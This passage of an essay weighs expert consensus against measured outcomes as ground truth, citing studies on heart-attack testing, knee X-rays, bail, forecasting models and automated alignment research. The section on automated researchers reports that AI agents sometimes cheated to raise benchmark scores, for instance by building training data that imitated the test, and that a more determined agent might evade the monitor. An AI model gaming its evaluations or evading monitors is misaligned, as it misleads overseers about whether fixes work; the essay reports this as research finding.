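Other recent benchmarks take experts' opinions from decisions the experts had already made. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine learning conference and labels them with the reviewers' soundness scores. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals written by AI agents with the work that human researchers in the same area went on to do, and finds that the proposals fell well short of matching that work. In a separate blind review,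 experts gave the worst ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. *IdeaTaste* takes this as a sign that those ideas were weak rather than overlooked opportunities.

That may be right, since most unusual ideas fail. But the blind review is not a fully independent check. If a field's researchers share a blind spot, they will neglect certain ideas when choosing projects and mark them down when reviewing, so both measures would make a good neglected idea look bad.

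### The argument that people construct every ground truth

Some people defend expert consensus by arguing that there is nothing firmer to compare it with. Högberg and colleagues support that premise with examples in which the data came from instruments. Researchers cataloguing fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image of the spot without it and a later image with it. A recent crater in a place that nobody had photographed earlier would therefore count as "not fresh". In another project, a model classified Martian terrain into 14 categories with 74% accuracy, and a retrained model reached 92% after the researchers merged the categories into five. Which set is better depends on what it is for, such as choosing a landing site.

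One argument for this view is that if measurements also depend on human choices, they have no special authority over a panel of experts. Högberg and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, and instead recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and reporting how the results differ.

The conclusion doesn't follow, either. People chose what "fresh" would mean, but the images then determined which craters qualified, and the results could have surprised every geologist on the project. A panel can't be surprised in this way when its own opinion is the standard. The argument accurately describes how people make datasets, including those based on consensus, but it gives no reason to think that a consensus is correct.

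Expert agreement works much better as ground truth for questions of definition. Gitau notes that the World Health Organization's criteria for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, require that abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the bone marrow. Experts chose that threshold, so as long as the profession uses it, they can't all be wrong about what the diagnosis requires. They could still be wrong about which patients above the threshold will fall ill, or who will benefit from treatment.

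Gitau describes correctness in this kind of task as "coherence with a professional standard". This definition works well for the threshold but poorly for a prediction, because an estimate that most doctors share would count as correct even when it is far too high, as it was for the positive mammogram.

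## The view that measured outcomes outrank expert opinion

A doctor who tells a woman with a positive mammogram that she has a 50% chance of cancer has made a prediction. Following up enough such women will show whether it was right, whatever other doctors think. People who put outcomes first see most expert labels as similar claims. For example, a biopsy or the patient's later health can refute a radiologist's label of "cancer" on a scan. They argue that developers should train and score AI systems against records of what happened, where these exist, and score the experts the same way.

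A single outcome is a crude guide to a probability, because a patient either has the disease or doesn't. But if the true chance is t, the share of n similar patients who turn out to have the disease misses t by an expected squared error of

t(1 − t)/n,

which shrinks towards zero as records accumulate. A panel's average, by contrast, keeps whatever error its members share. In the earlier example of a disease with a true chance of 10%, the average of 100 doctors was about 40 points too high, but the records of 100 similar patients would typically be off by only 3 points. This assumes that the records are complete and measure the right thing, and often they don't.

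### Clinical and statistical prediction

The classic evidence for this view comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl reviewed 20 studies in which people and formulas predicted the same thing, such as whether a prisoner would break parole, and researchers checked both predictions against what happened. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl later compared clinical prediction, which a person makes by informal thought, sometimes with colleagues, with mechanical prediction, which a fixed procedure such as an equation produces. Across 136 studies, they found mechanical prediction "almost invariably equal to or superior to" clinical prediction.

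*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reports that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Mechanical prediction did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6–16%. In about half of the studies, neither did substantially better. Meehl put the share favouring clinicians at no more than 5% in a 1996 preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A separate meta-analysis of 67 studies, limited to mental health practitioners, found a 13% gain in accuracy from statistical methods in its most stringent sample.

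In general medicine, however, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes from a limited set of studies that such rules are "rarely superior to clinical judgment". No rule both missed fewer diagnoses than doctors and ruled out disease in more patients. Usually a rule did better on one measure and worse on the other, which may mean only that the rule and the doctors used different thresholds for diagnosis. Doctors who examine a patient may also notice things that a short rule leaves out.

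Even where formulas outperform clinicians, it may be because formulas are consistent, while a clinician can judge the same case differently on different days. That inconsistency is random error, which a panel of clinicians could also reduce. So this literature is good evidence that an individual expert's judgment is not the best available standard, but much weaker evidence that experts share a bias. To show a shared bias, a study would have to find that experts' mistakes tend in the same direction.

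### Testing for heart attack

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) looked for that direction in a common emergency decision, whether to test a patient for a new blockage in the heart's arteries. The definitive test is invasive and costs tens of thousands of dollars, but a missed blockage can kill the patient.

They used records of 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. On a random part of the data, they trained a model to predict whether a test would lead to a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The model used 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived, from the main symptom to two years of laboratory results. They then examined doctors' decisions about the remaining patients.

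Many tests had little chance of helping. Among tested patients, 1% of the lowest-risk tenth went on to treatment, compared with 55% of the highest-risk tenth. Testing as a whole cost about $90,000 per year of life saved, which is below a common cut-off for good value of $150,000, but 62% of the tests exceeded that cut-off.

Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, including most of the group with the highest predicted risk. This alone doesn't prove a mistake, because doctors can see how ill a patient looks and read an electrocardiogram (ECG), and the model had neither kind of information. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added ECGs for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. Trusting the original model over the doctors would have meant greatly overestimating the doctors' errors.

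Instead, they looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk of a major cardiac event, including death, exceeds 2% in that period. Among untested patients, 15.6% of the highest-risk group and 6.8% of the next group had such an event. These two groups together made up less than 1% of untested patients, but about 7% of untested patients were in groups with a rate above 2%.

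Even among high-risk untested patients who never had an ECG, 4.3% had a cardiac event, more than twice the threshold. Frailty is unlikely to explain why these patients went untested, because doctors who recognised the danger but judged a patient too frail for treatment would normally still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

Chance differences between shifts gave a more direct check. Some shifts tested more patients than others, and patients had little say in which team was on duty. On average, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts did no better. But among those at highest predicted risk, deaths within a year were about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a reduction of roughly a third. The comparison assumes that the extra testing, and not some other difference between shifts, caused the reduction. This is more believable because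 age, sex and risk factors for heart disease were similar across shifts, and the benefit appeared only in patients at high risk of a blockage.

American health policymakers have long assumed that doctors over-test because insurers pay them for each test. Payment can explain over-testing, but not over-testing and under-testing together. Suppose a doctor tests everyone whose estimated risk h exceeds a cut-off k, and a test is worthwhile only if the true risk b exceeds k*. Payment gives the doctor a reason to set k below k*. If the estimates are accurate, so that h = b, every patient with b > k* also has h > k and gets a test. A doctor who tests low-risk patients and fails to test high-risk ones must therefore be misjudging the risks. On shifts when doctors tested less, testing also fell by similar proportions at both ends of the risk range, from 3.0% to 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients and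 from 32.3% to 5.8% of the highest-risk ones.

Some of the misjudgment had a clear direction. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test. Chest pain does indicate a blockage, but doctors gave it more weight than it deserved. Mullainathan and Obermeyer explain this with a model of stereotyping, in which the doctor's estimate is

P(blockage | symptom) × g( P(symptom | blockage) / P(symptom | no blockage) ),

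where g rises with the ratio in brackets. The ratio measures how typical the symptom is of a blockage compared with other conditions. The correct probability already takes it into account, so a doctor who reasons this way counts it twice. Nine of the 16 symptoms they examined were typical in this sense. The patients whose symptoms looked most like a heart attack were 16.2 points more likely to get a test than others at the same predicted risk, as if their true risk had risen from the middle of the range to the top 2%.

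Psychologists have known since the 1970s that laypeople judge likelihood by resemblance to a stereotype, a habit called representativeness. Chest pain is the stereotypical sign of a heart attack, both in textbooks and to the public. The study shows doctors making a familiar lay error, but it doesn't compare them directly with laypeople, who weren't asked to assess these patients. Doctors who had practised longer matched their tests to risk somewhat better, which is some reason to trust experience.

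Mullainathan and Obermeyer found both errors again beyond the one elite hospital, in a national sample of 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, though those records lacked ECGs and arrival times. A developer who trained a system on doctors' testing decisions would teach it to favour typical-looking patients. Training on test results instead would leave a gap, known as selective labels, because results exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Outcomes give the rate of cardiac events among untested patients, but clinicians made the judgment that 2% is high enough to consider testing.

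### Knee X-rays and reported pain

In the heart study, doctors gave too much weight to something they could see. Experts can also agree on a scale that leaves something out. In the United States, Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays get the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, such as from stress, or the grades might miss damage inside it. Radiologists usually use the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations.

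To distinguish between these explanations, researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays from 2,877 patients, labeling each knee with the patient's own pain score instead of the radiologist's grade. They then tested the network on 1,295 other patients and compared how much of the gaps in pain its predictions and the radiologists' grades each explained.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap after adjusting for radiologists' grades | Gap after adjusting for the network's score |
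|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9.7 (9% explained) | 6.1 (43% explained) |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 3.5 (16% explained) | 2.9 (32% explained) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 4.9 (8% explained) | 3.7 (30% explained) |

The network's score explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.2 to 11.8.

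Training on the grades could not have revealed this. Suppose the damage that causes pain is g + u, where g is the part radiologists' grades capture and u is visible damage they ignore. A network trained on the grades is rewarded only for predicting g, and it is penalised for giving different scores to two knees that have the same grade but differ in u. A network that copied the grades perfectly would leave the racial gap at 9.7 points, the same as with the radiologists' grades. The grades and other features that radiologists commonly measure accounted for only 73% of the variation in the actual network's score, so it had apparently picked up something else.

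The network also predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group, which suggests that it was not simply recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and using that to guess at pain. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the new network explained only 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse sets.

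Neither measure predicted an individual's pain well. The network explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, and the grades explained 10%. The researchers also couldn't identify which features the network used. They estimate that replacing the grades with the network's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%, but nobody has tested whether those patients would benefit.

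Laypeople have no opinion about Kellgren–Lawrence grades, so this isn't a misconception they share with radiologists. Of these examples, it still shows most clearly why the source of a label matters, because both networks would have been trained on the same images with only the labels changed.

### Training forecasting models on what happened

Medical records take years to collect, whereas elections, court rulings and interest-rate decisions supply answers constantly. "Time creates free supervision", as Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) put it in *Future-as-Label*. They gave an open language model, Qwen3-32B, news from before a cut-off date and asked for the probability of a later event. The reward was

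y log(p) + (1 − y) log(1 − p),

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Like the Brier score, this rewards honest probabilities. After training on 5,120 questions, the model's Brier score on 293 questions from Metaculus fell from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error halved. It also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211.

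Turtel and colleagues contrast this with having one language model judge another's answers. A judge that reads the same information as the forecaster may have the same biases, whereas an outcome adds information the forecaster didn't have. Someone or something still has to determine the outcome, and in this experiment another language model did so by searching later news, discarding unclear cases. Its mistakes would add errors to the labels, but it had no access to the forecasts, so it could not favour answers that resembled its own.

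Outcomes can still teach the wrong lesson if the training method handles them badly. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training strengthens the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version divides each difference from the average by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model answers 90% once and 100% once. If the event happens, the overconfident answer has the better Brier score by 0.01. If it doesn't, the honest answer is better by 0.19. On average, honesty wins:

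0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019, against 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.

With only two answers, dividing by the spread turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1, whatever the margin. The overconfident answer wins nine times in ten, so training pushes the model towards 100%.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the standard method, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 7.9% fell in those ranges. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers, where the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one answer to another. They also dropped the division, and trained their model to forecast each event on several dates before the result, so that each outcome provided several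 training examples. The model's multi-answer Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626.

Other developers report similar gains. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post with the forecasting company Mantic, describes training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions with known answers. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of the best general models of the time. On this scale, 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight. The model also made different mistakes from most of the others, so it received the largest weight, 40%, in the best combination of models. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) shows how to generate many training questions from daily news instead of relying on prediction markets.

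These models had not overtaken the crowd, though. The 2025 model from Turtel, Franklin and colleagues beat OpenAI's o1, with a Brier score of 0.190 against 0.202, but the market price scored 0.151. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to search for its own evidence and report that it beat Claude Opus 4.5, 0.254 to 0.256. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.250 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The task was hard because Afifi and colleagues left out questions that traders considered nearly settled and hid the market price from the models, but the crowd scored 0.189 on the same questions. When the models were given the price, none reliably beat it.

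A market price summarizes opinions, so in these tests collective judgment was still more accurate than models trained on outcomes. This is compatible with the view that outcomes come first, because the crowd's advantage could only be found by checking predictions against outcomes. Traders also lose money when they are wrong, which is feedback that a panel of labellers usually doesn't get.

### Automated researchers scored on measured failures

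Like forecasting, some AI safety work has measurable results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to make small open models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to read the literature, propose training methods, test them and see the scores.

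The agents' score came from three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting the others. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on larger models.

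For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic, which ran the study with members of its fellowship programme, reports that on deception the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score across several runs, while the human ideas closed an average of 20%.

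The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs after every result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. In another 30 runs, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, so it is hard to say whether the agents had better ideas than the experts or just far more feedback. People who favour outcomes could reasonably cite either explanation as support, since both depend on measuring results instead of asking which idea sounds best.

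The measurements depend partly on opinion, because people chose the benchmarks and a language model grades the answers on some of them. In an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the later version, they dropped "objective" and wrote that benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance take the place of open-ended human judgment. The later wording is more accurate, because if the people who built a benchmark misunderstood sycophancy, an agent could score well by learning their misunderstanding.

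The agents also sometimes cheated to raise their scores, which a monitor found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier result, and in others it built training data that imitated the test. None of the confirmed cheats became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent might evade the monitor.

They limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Some failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, and the agents in this study would have had no score to improve for those. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research also includes important tasks whose results are hard to check, where automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

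## When outcome data should override expert consensus

Outcome records can be as biased as a panel of doctors. Suppose an event truly happens in a share t of cases, but in a share r of the cases that reach the records. The rate that someone calculates from n records then misses t by an expected squared error of

(r − t)² + r(1 − r)/n.

The second term shrinks as records accumulate, but the first doesn't, just as adding experts to a panel doesn't reduce their shared bias. Outcomes should overrule experts only when there is reason to think that r is closer to t than the experts are. Researchers have studied several reasons it might not be.

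### Selective labels

American judges who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail have to predict whether that person, if released, would miss court or commit a crime. Court records show how released defendants behaved, but not what the jailed ones would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper, gave this difficulty its name.

Suppose judges release 60 of 100 defendants, and 9 of the 60 offend. If 16 of the 40 in jail would also have offended, the true rate is 25%, but the records show 15% and would still show 15% after a million cases. A model trained on these records could be badly wrong about particular groups. For example, judges might release young men with long criminal histories only when a parent comes to court to vouch for them. If those few behave well, the model will rate the whole group as safe.

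D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem in small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the AI system rejected applicants the loan officers had approved, but applicants the officers had rejected got no loan and so had no repayment record. Suppose the system would approve 700 applicants, and officers had approved 550 of them, of whom 44 defaulted. Nobody knows how many of the other 150 would have defaulted, so the system's default rate could be anywhere from 6% (44 of 700) to 28% (194 of 700).

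In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) narrowed this gap for bail by comparing lenient judges with stricter ones, since courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. They started with everyone the lenient judges released, then used a model to choose the riskiest of them to jail until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. Because the records cover all of these people, they could compare the crime that remained with the crime among the people stricter judges released. In one simulation, following the model cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. These are best-case figures, and no court tried the policy.

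D'Amour explains that if a court randomly selects the cases in which judges see an AI recommendation, researchers can work out exactly how much the recommendation changes the accuracy of the judges' decisions. But they can only work out a range for how well the AI system would do alone.

A simpler approach is to use an outcome that becomes known whatever the expert does. Doctors can often tell afterwards that a patient had a stroke, even if the emergency department missed it. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, used this to show that doctors in Florida missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients, mostly because they tested those patients less. Test results alone would have left out those missed strokes.

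### Proxy outcomes

A complete record can still measure the wrong thing. Many American health systems use software to choose patients for extra help from nurses and doctors. One widely used program predicts how much each patient's care will cost over the next year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more to treat. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's scores with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

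The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the extra help, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, because they received less care. If the program had treated equally ill patients equally, the Black share of automatically qualified patients would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

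The program predicted its own label well, so checking it against that label could not have revealed this. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions.

The researchers measured illness by counting diagnoses, which probably understates the racial gap because people who see doctors less get fewer diagnoses. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed a gap in the same direction. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national dataset and worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the new label removed more than 80% of the bias on one measure.

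A doctor who insisted that a Black patient was sicker than her score indicated would often have been right, but a developer who used cost as ground truth would have marked that doctor wrong. Doctors reviewed patients before enrolling them and could have corrected for the scores, but they hardly did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among people with the same scores.

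### Who seeks care and who gets tested

An entry such as "stroke" in a hospital database looks like a plain fact about a patient, but other people's decisions helped to put it there:

P(recorded stroke) = P(stroke) × P(patient seeks care | stroke) × P(doctor tests and finds it | stroke and care).

Two groups with the same 2% risk of stroke can have different recorded rates. If 90% of those affected in one group go to hospital and doctors diagnose 90% of those who go, the records show a rate of 1.6%. If the figures in the other group are 60% and 70%, the records show 0.8%. A model trained on these records would rate the first group as twice as likely to have a stroke.

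Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that mismeasured health data can make algorithms reproduce and even magnify existing errors. When they trained a model to predict strokes from hospital records, some of its predictors, such as sinusitis and colonoscopies, had no obvious connection with the brain. People who see a doctor about their sinuses or get screened also tend to go to hospital when something feels wrong, so the model was partly predicting who uses health care.

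Careful researchers can correct some of this. For their later study of missed heart attacks, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021, appendix) built an outcome measure that didn't rely on the first doctor's decision to test. They counted later diagnoses of heart attack, but only where a blood test confirmed damage to the heart, because hospitals can earn more by billing for serious conditions. They also counted cardiac arrests, and linked the hospital's files to Social Security data to include people who collapsed and died at home, whose deaths a hospital doesn't record. The measure would still miss a patient who had a mild heart attack, stayed at home and recovered.

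### Outcomes that experts bring about

Most people who survive a cardiac arrest but later die in hospital do so after doctors and relatives decide to stop life support, because the doctors expect no meaningful recovery. The death then appears to confirm the prognosis. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes an imagined patient, Hans, whose family and physician make this decision on good evidence, after which nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

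In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), 38 specialists reviewed the cases of 1,431 patients at one American centre who died after doctors limited or withdrew treatment, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The specialists estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. At least one reviewer put the chance at 1% or more in 63.8% of cases, and all reviewers did so in 15.9%. They agreed on a chance above 10% in 18 cases.

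The possible error is widespread if even a 1% chance of recovery matters, but rare if we count only patients with a good chance. The reviewers also knew that all these patients had died, and hindsight may have lowered their estimates. Those estimates are also expert opinion, which Elmer and colleagues needed to correct the outcome data because the treating doctors' decisions had removed the only other evidence.

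Better evidence comes from patients who stayed on life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people in Germany who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors continued treatment for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had recovered well. Of the 29 in this group with a recorded result for pupil and corneal reflexes, 5 had lacked both in the first week, which is a standard bad sign. But nobody with two or more bad signs within 14 days recovered well. That supports the doctors' pessimism when several signs agree, although zero errors in 33 good recoveries is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

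Using a predictive model can make its forecasts come true in the same way. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best predictions. These patients have slow-growing tumours, which respond less well to radiotherapy than fast-growing ones.

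Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two kinds of tumour are equally common. When the hospital treated everyone, six-month survival was 60% for patients with slow tumours and 40% for those with fast ones. Under the new policy, survival stays at 60% in the slow group and falls to 20% in the fast group. The model's score on a standard measure of how well it separates survivors from non-survivors rises from 0.60 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model looks more accurate because it has led doctors to withhold a treatment that worked.

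The model would fail a calibration check here because it predicted 40% survival for the fast group, but so would a model that led doctors to save patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they analyse, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed any patient's outcome.

### Confirmed findings that would never have done harm

A biopsy can correctly identify a cancer that would never have made the patient ill, which doctors call overdiagnosis. The best-known case is thyroid cancer in South Korea, where many people added a cheap ultrasound scan to their routine screening. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in 2014 that doctors diagnosed thyroid cancer 15 times as often in 2011 as in 1993, while deaths from it hardly changed. If the extra cancers had been dangerous, deaths should have risen unless early treatment offset the increase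 almost exactly. It is much more likely that most of them were harmless.

Screening can raise survival rates without anyone living longer. If 60 of 100 patients with dangerous tumours survive five years, the survival rate is 60%. If screening also finds harmless tumours in 300 other people, all of whom survive five years, the rate rises to 90% (360 of 400).

If biopsy results were the ground truth, a radiologist who advised leaving a small cancerous thyroid lump alone would be marked wrong, even if the advice was sensible. A biopsy shows whether the lump is cancer, but the patient needs to know whether it will harm her. Pathologists can't reliably tell that from a single small tumour, but comparing similar populations with and without screening shows roughly how many of the extra cancers found by screening were harmless.

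### Broken legs

If 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, then 80% is the best estimate of a particular delinquent's chance of reoffending for someone who knows nothing else about him. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that the individual's chance doesn't follow from the group's rate, and people who distrust statistical prediction often object that every case is different. Paul Meehl, who championed formulas, granted that an expert sometimes does know something else. In his example, a reliable formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but a colleague who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula.

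A broken leg is a good reason to override a model's prediction that someone will go to the cinema, because the injury is rare, easy to verify and almost decisive. Experts may think they have found such a strong exception far more often than they have. When an expert and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so overriding the model improves accuracy only if the expert is right in more than half of those disagreements.

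Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, evaluated bail judges in a large American city who saw an algorithm's risk score and could override its recommendation. A judge might override it because she wants to release more people, which isn't a mistake about risk, so they compared each judge's rate of misconduct among released defendants (missed court dates and new arrests) with the rate the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share. Random assignment of cases helped them estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

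On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding at random. The 10% who beat it had about as much experience as the others and used the information in the score in much the same way, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to race and other demographic facts. The less accurate judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing that somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, though such an arrest has little bearing on the next case.

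Research in other fields is mixed but mostly unfavourable to overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which managers who often overruled a hiring test hired worse employees, and another in which most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit. AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received information about the patient's circumstances.

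### How many outcomes it takes

The number of outcomes needed to overturn a consensus depends mostly on how far the consensus is from the true rate. Suppose doctors agree that 50% of women with a positive screening mammogram have cancer, the true figure is 9%, and a clinic follows up 20 consecutive women with positive results. The chance of finding five or fewer cancers would be about 2% if the doctors were right, but it is over 99% at the true rate, so 20 cases will usually reveal the error.

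Now suppose the consensus is 10% and the truth is 12%. For a test that wrongly rejects a correct consensus 5% of the time and detects this error 80% of the time, the usual approximation is

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the consensus figure and p₁ the true one. With 0.10 and 0.12 this gives

n = (0.588 + 0.273)² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,850.

Halving the gap between two rates roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to tell them apart. For many decisions, rates of 10% and 12% lead to the same action, so the consensus can stand until better records are available.

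One striking outcome proves little in either dispute. When the disputed rates are 50% and 9%, one woman with cancer favours 50%, the wrong answer, by a factor of 5.6, while one healthy woman favours 9% by a factor of only 1.8. In the closer dispute, one cancer favours 12% over 10% by a factor of 1.2, far less weight than doctors give a patient they remember nearly missing.

The 20 women also have to be typical of women who get routine screening. We couldn't learn anything about routine screening from patients at a clinic for people with breast lumps, even if we had data on 20,000 of them.

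### Conditions for an override

These cases suggest a test for when outcome data should replace the experts' answer. The test is a synthesis rather than a published standard, and each condition guards against a fault researchers have found in practice.

| Outcomes should override when … | If not |
|---|---|
| they measure what the experts were asked | Look for a closer measure, or train on several and compare the results |
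| the records include cases whatever the expert decided | Compare strict and lenient experts who got similar cases by chance, use an event that comes to light later, or report a range |
| neither the label nor a decision based on it produced them | Use cases where nobody acted on the label, or run a randomised trial |
| there are enough of them for the size of the disagreement | Keep the consensus provisionally and collect more |
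| the experts have no relevant information that the data lack | Let experts override in single cases, record their reasons and check the results |

When outcome data fail a condition for overriding expert consensus, the consensus may still be wrong. If neither gives a trustworthy answer, a developer should mark the question as unsettled or leave it out of the answer key. Flawed data can justify an override in some cases where the direction or maximum size of the error is known. For example, if records probably overcount cancers and still show far fewer than doctors expect, correcting the records would widen the disagreement.

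In the first example, mammograms, practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey put the chance of cancer after a positive result at 50%, while published evidence supports 3–9%. Biopsies and later diagnoses show fairly directly whether a woman had cancer. Some of those cancers are harmless (overdiagnosis), so the chance of a dangerous one is even lower. Not every woman with a positive result has a biopsy, but missed cancers usually come to light later. If researchers found cancer in 60 of 1,000 women with positive results and lost track of another 100, the rate would be only 16% even if all 100 had cancer. Doctors' beliefs don't affect whether a woman has cancer, although they may lead to more biopsies and so to more harmless findings. The gap is so large that 20 cases would be enough to show it, and screening programmes have many thousands.

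Expert consensus might still deserve priority if the experts had information that the data lacked. But the survey described a woman with no symptoms or special risk factors, so they had none. The outcome figure should therefore replace the consensus in the answer key. A doctor who feels a lump in a real patient does have extra information and should raise the estimate for her, but not for women in general.

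The case for overriding experts with outcome data is more mixed in bail decisions. Suppose most judges in a city consider a certain kind of defendant too risky to release, and a model trained on court records rates that kind as safe. Court records measure missed hearings well, but a new arrest is only a proxy for a new crime, since police don't catch everyone and watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Jail also prevents the outcomes being measured, so a jailed defendant's clean record is no evidence of what they would have done if released. Random assignment of defendants to strict and lenient judges can fill much of this gap if the lenient judges released enough defendants of that kind, but the model's rating is a guess if no judge releases them.

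Where the repair works, a large city's court has enough cases to compare the model with its judges as a group, though perhaps not with each judge individually. The evidence from Angelova and colleagues suggests that the court should then follow the model's ranking of risk by default. Because about one judge in ten did know something useful, it should also let judges depart from the ranking, ask them to write down why, and check later whether those departures helped. The court can't work out from the records how many people to release in total, because that depends on how much weight it gives to a defendant's freedom against the risk to others.

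## The view that experts must first be tested on questions with known answers

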